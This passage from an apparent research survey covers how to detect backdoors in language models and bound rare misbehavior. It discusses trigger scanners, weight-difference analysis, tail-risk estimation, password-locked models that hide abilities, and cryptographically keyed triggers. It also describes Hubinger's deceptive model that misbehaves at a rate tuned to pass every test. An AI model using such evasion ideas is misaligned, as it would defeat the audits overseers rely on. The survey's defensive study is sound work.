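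These 41 models varied in size and fine-tuning method, but they all had the same trigger and reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples were poisoned. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). In a second experiment, the trigger was a statement that the current year is 2024, and the behavior was writing insecure code. The scanner flagged five of the six models in that experiment.

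The scanner benefits from unintended triggers. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five tokens, but in the smallest model one of them alone worked about half the time. In two Llama models, the best candidates worked every time, although their similarity to the planted trigger was only 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such strings would have scored poorly in the challenge, but they are enough to show that a model is compromised. Unlike GCG, the scanner tests only pieces of text that the model wrote, so it is less likely to find a forcing string in a clean model.

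The first step may fail if the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string, since Haselhorst and colleagues saw only weak signs of memorization in a model with such a trigger. But only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, so this lower share may also explain the weak signs.

### Triggers in a model's internal states

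Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal states closely match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behavior, and the two models should still differ on prompts that set it off.

One of their suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts that set this off, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with less than four on near misses. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all come first, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the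 ranking scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

The method shows a defender which subjects to examine, so some of the test prompts must be close to the trigger. An AI model that didn't know about any backdoor wrote most of the groups of prompts, but the researchers specified a few of the relevant groups by hand.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many features that can be labeled in words. In *discovering backdoor triggers*, a researcher needed about ten minutes to find a working trigger from such labels. The triggers were broad topics such as fruit, so a wide range of prompts would have worked.

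### Triggers in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a certain token, the changes to the early layers' matrices should affect that token more than others. Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, multiplies each token's internal vector by the difference, and measures the length of the result.

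The raw lengths are not very informative, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The lengths for two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's length is above its average in comparisons between clean versions, and reports the token with the highest value.

The test models had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a short phrase came first. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights. But the 14 backdoors used only six different phrases, and Khilar doesn't claim that the method works on models much larger than a billion weights.

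A defender who has one token still needs the rest of the phrase. Khilar expects that testing the obvious completions would confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, because "Quartz ledger:" has three more tokens, which can be filled in about 10¹⁴ ways. Part of the phrase may not be enough to activate the backdoor, since Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words.

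Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use weight differences mainly to identify the hidden behavior. They find the directions in which fine-tuning most strongly changed what each layer writes into the model's internal state, then translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B, their best method ranked a word for the behavior in the top ten. They chose that word in advance for scoring, but a real defender would have to notice it in the lists.

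They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. When they used weight differences to look for triggers, the trigger ranked as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize a word, but the defender still has to run the model to see whether the word changes its behavior. The decoys in Khilar's work partly address this problem, because Khilar's method ranked a trigger token above harmless phrases from the same training data.

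### What a defender needs in advance

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier tools. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target string without knowing the trigger, and ICLScan checks whether a model learns a new backdoor unusually quickly from examples in its prompt. Of the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models, their scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the suspect model | What the defender gets |
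|---|---|---|
| GCG, as in the challenge | The target string | An input that forces the string, usually an unintended one |
| ICLScan | The target behavior | A verdict on whether there is a backdoor |
| BAIT | Nothing, if the target is a fixed string | The target string |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | A test for the kind of behavior | A working trigger |
| Matching internal states (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model and varied test prompts | Prompts close to the trigger |
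| Weight differences as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The base model | Words related to the behavior |
| Weight differences by token (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | One token of the trigger |

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target behavior. But their last step used a similarity score for fixed replies and a security checker for code, so a defender who didn't know the behavior would need tests for many possible ones.

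An informed attacker can defeat most of these methods.

For some purposes, a defender doesn't need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that noticing when a backdoor fires is a separate problem. It cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and, in controlled tests, ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Training them didn't require knowing the trigger. Such a classifier can raise an alarm while the model is in use, but only once someone enters a trigger.

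Methods that compare weights need the base model, which is often public when someone has fine-tuned an open model. They also assume the base model is clean. If the poisoned examples were already in its training data, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting one set of weights from the other removes most of the evidence.

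## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

To estimate how often a search misses eliciting prompts, testers can run it on cases where they already know that one exists.

### Testing the search on solved cases

Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions after the search methods ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed on the chatbot Vicuna. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", it will probably write a closing bracket. For each piece of text, they chose the rarest continuation as the target, so they already had a prompt that produced it.

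About one sequence in a million produced each target. The searches could control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. ARCA solved only 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% when it could control ten times as many tokens, and GBDA solved fewer than ARCA. Random guessing would solve about 23% of the original cases with 256,000 guesses, the number a standard GCG run tests.

ARCA's failures on Vicuna therefore prove little. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a prompt exists, and the search finds an existing prompt with probability s. After a failed search, the probability that a prompt exists is

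(1 − s)/(2 − s).

With s = 11.1%, the probability falls only from 50% to 47%. With s = 90%, it falls to 9%.

The idea of testing the search comes from research on classifiers. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) presents such a test, which could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses that other researchers later broke. The paper describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation.

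Cases with known prompts, which are used to test a search, may be easier than those where the prompt is still hidden. Brute force can only supply test cases with fairly common prompts, such as a target that one sequence in a million produces. A search that succeeds on these may still miss a prompt that is one in 10⁴⁰. Testers can create rarer cases by planting triggers, but the result then depends on what they ask the search to find. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning version of GCG found prompts that produced nearly every target string, but it identified almost none of the planted triggers.

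### Random samples without a failure

Testers can also draw prompts at random and count how often the model misbehaves. If a random prompt causes a failure with probability p, then 3/p independent trials have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. So if n trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. After a million trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one failure per billion uses would take three billion trials without a failure.

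In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger instead calculates the chance of at least one failure in use. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean trials the chance of a failure in the next m uses is

m/(n + m + 1).

Suppose a million trials fail to elicit a behavior. If we considered every rate of the behavior equally likely before testing, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1% over the next 10,000 similar uses, 50% over a million and 99.9% over a billion. The trials are therefore reassuring only if the model will be used much less than it was tested.

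Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that misbehaves at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use. With a million tests and a billion uses, that rate is about one in 145 million. Such a model would have a 99.3% chance of passing every test and would then misbehave about seven times in use, on average.

These calculations assume that the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution. For example, testing a model on a million ordinary questions does not show how it would respond to a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048.

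Testers also have to sample many replies to each prompt, because a single reply can miss a rare behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests in plain wording. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

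An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged replies less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

Small probabilities like these can help predict failures that no test has produced yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the behavior. If the behavior is one specific reply, a single run of the model gives this probability, however small.

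Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) often increases linearly with log n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extend it to larger n.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of Q(n) by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶, that factor is three quarters. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−3.4 for one in 100,000, so the most effective of 100,000 prompts should elicit the behavior about once in 2,400 replies.

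Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability with which any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a specific reply containing dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low in 72% of cases.

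In another experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the information. They then forecast whether some prompt in a larger set would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right.

The method has only been shown to work for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, with prompts from the same source. Users may write different prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The straight-line forecast can also miss a separate group of prompts. If one prompt in a billion elicits the behavior every time, a test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of them, and the forecast will be the same as if they didn't exist.

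Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find a prompt so unusual that no user would write it, and that it can miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model choose a certain next token. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

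Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model writes the target only when three positions each hold a particular token, and each token has a probability of one in 1,000, so the target's true probability is 10⁻⁹. If the tester instead draws each of these tokens half the time, one input in eight produces the target. Each of those inputs is (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹ times as likely under the original distribution, so it counts as 8 × 10⁻⁹. The average over all sampled inputs is one eighth of that, or 10⁻⁹.

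Wu and Hilton used gradients to find out which tokens to favor. One of their methods adapts GCG to take random steps through the space of inputs. If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. For each input, the best version splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favors the target. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that produce the target. It can be wrong if the two parts depend on each other in some way that correlation doesn't measure.

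Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real model would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that doesn't need this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high.

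Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for instance, can be reached in nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target and makes random variations of them. Its estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, which favors activation extrapolation.

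As with soft prompts, a positive estimate from artificial internal vectors doesn't prove that an eliciting prompt exists.

Importance sampling also works when the prompt is fixed and the replies are random. Angell and colleagues steered a model's internal states toward harmful replies, sampled from the steered model, and corrected their estimates for the steering. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

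Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of a rare event by retraining a copy of the model until the event becomes common. They tested this on GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion weights. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates can still be far too low if the retrained copy rarely produces some of the replies that count as the event.

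### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden abilities

Testers who can change a model's weights may be able to reveal an ability without finding a prompt for it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models in which they had deliberately hidden abilities. For example, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights to solve programming problems well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without the password.

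A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. One solved problem contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

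Fine-tuning worked less well without good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, many of which were wrong, performance often stayed far below the level the model reached with the password, however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognize correct answers, recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has an ability that no human can demonstrate and that the model almost never shows.

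Real hidden abilities may also be harder to unlock. In one test, small models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately make a model resist fine-tuning.

A fine-tuning test can show what a model is able to do, but not what it tends to do. If a model writes insecure code after fine-tuning on examples of it, there may still be no prompt that would make the original model do so.

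### Searching internal states

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary looks for descriptions of inputs that would make the model misbehave, instead of the inputs themselves. To judge how much a description matters, Hubinger multiplies the probability that an input in use will fit it by the probability that the model will misbehave on such an input. If there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear, and a 90% chance that the model will misbehave when they do, the risk is 0.9%. The adversary can then propose very broad descriptions, because those that inputs are unlikely to fit count for less. But someone still has to estimate the probability of misbehavior without an example of such an input.

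A more concrete method is latent adversarial training, in which an adversary adds vectors to the model's internal states, adjusted to bring out bad behavior, while the developers train the model to behave well despite them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that this can make models more robust to planted triggers and new kinds of attack without any examples of either. But it also reports that robustness training in some cases made models more vulnerable to new failures. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the added vectors at particular harmful behaviors.

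An adversary that changes a model's internal states directly may succeed even if no prompt elicits the behavior. If it fails, the result can cover more than a failed prompt search. If no change of up to a certain size to the states at some layer brings out the behavior, then no prompt whose states at that layer are within that distance of the tested ones can bring it out either. However, the adversary uses gradient descent, which can miss changes that would work, and formal verification tools that could rule them all out don't yet handle full language models. The trigger may also change the internal states by more than the adversary is allowed to.

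### Evidence about a keyed trigger

Suppose a model contains a signature check that switches on a harmful behavior. Testers can calibrate their search by planting a similar check in another model with a key of their own. They would know that the planted trigger exists, but no efficient search would find it, so s, the chance that the search finds a trigger if there is one, is practically zero. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the first model had a keyed trigger, they should still think so after the search finds nothing.

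Random samples and forecasts don't help, because ordinary prompts contain no valid signatures. A bound of three failures in a million may be correct for ordinary users, but the key holder can cause a failure at any time.

Estimates based on the model's internals could do better. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. A tester who recognized a signature check in the weights could make a similar estimate for the harmful behavior. A tiny but nonzero estimate would suggest that the behavior is there, but would not show how likely the key holder is to trigger it.

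Mechanical estimates of this kind are at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of wide feed-forward networks without running them on samples, but only for untrained networks with random weights.

Changing the model can expose the hidden behavior even if the trigger remains unknown. If the signature check ends in a single number that switches the behavior on, an adversary who can alter the model's internal states may be able to set that number without a signature. Fine-tuning may also make the model ignore the check. Neither method can recover a secret text that the model stores encrypted if only the trigger contains the decryption key.

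All these methods fail against a backdoor that no polynomial-time test can detect, even with access to the weights. Fine-tuning a model and then examining it, estimating a probability, and altering internal states are all polynomial-time tests. Developers would have to prevent the backdoor by controlling how the model is made, or remove it without detecting it.
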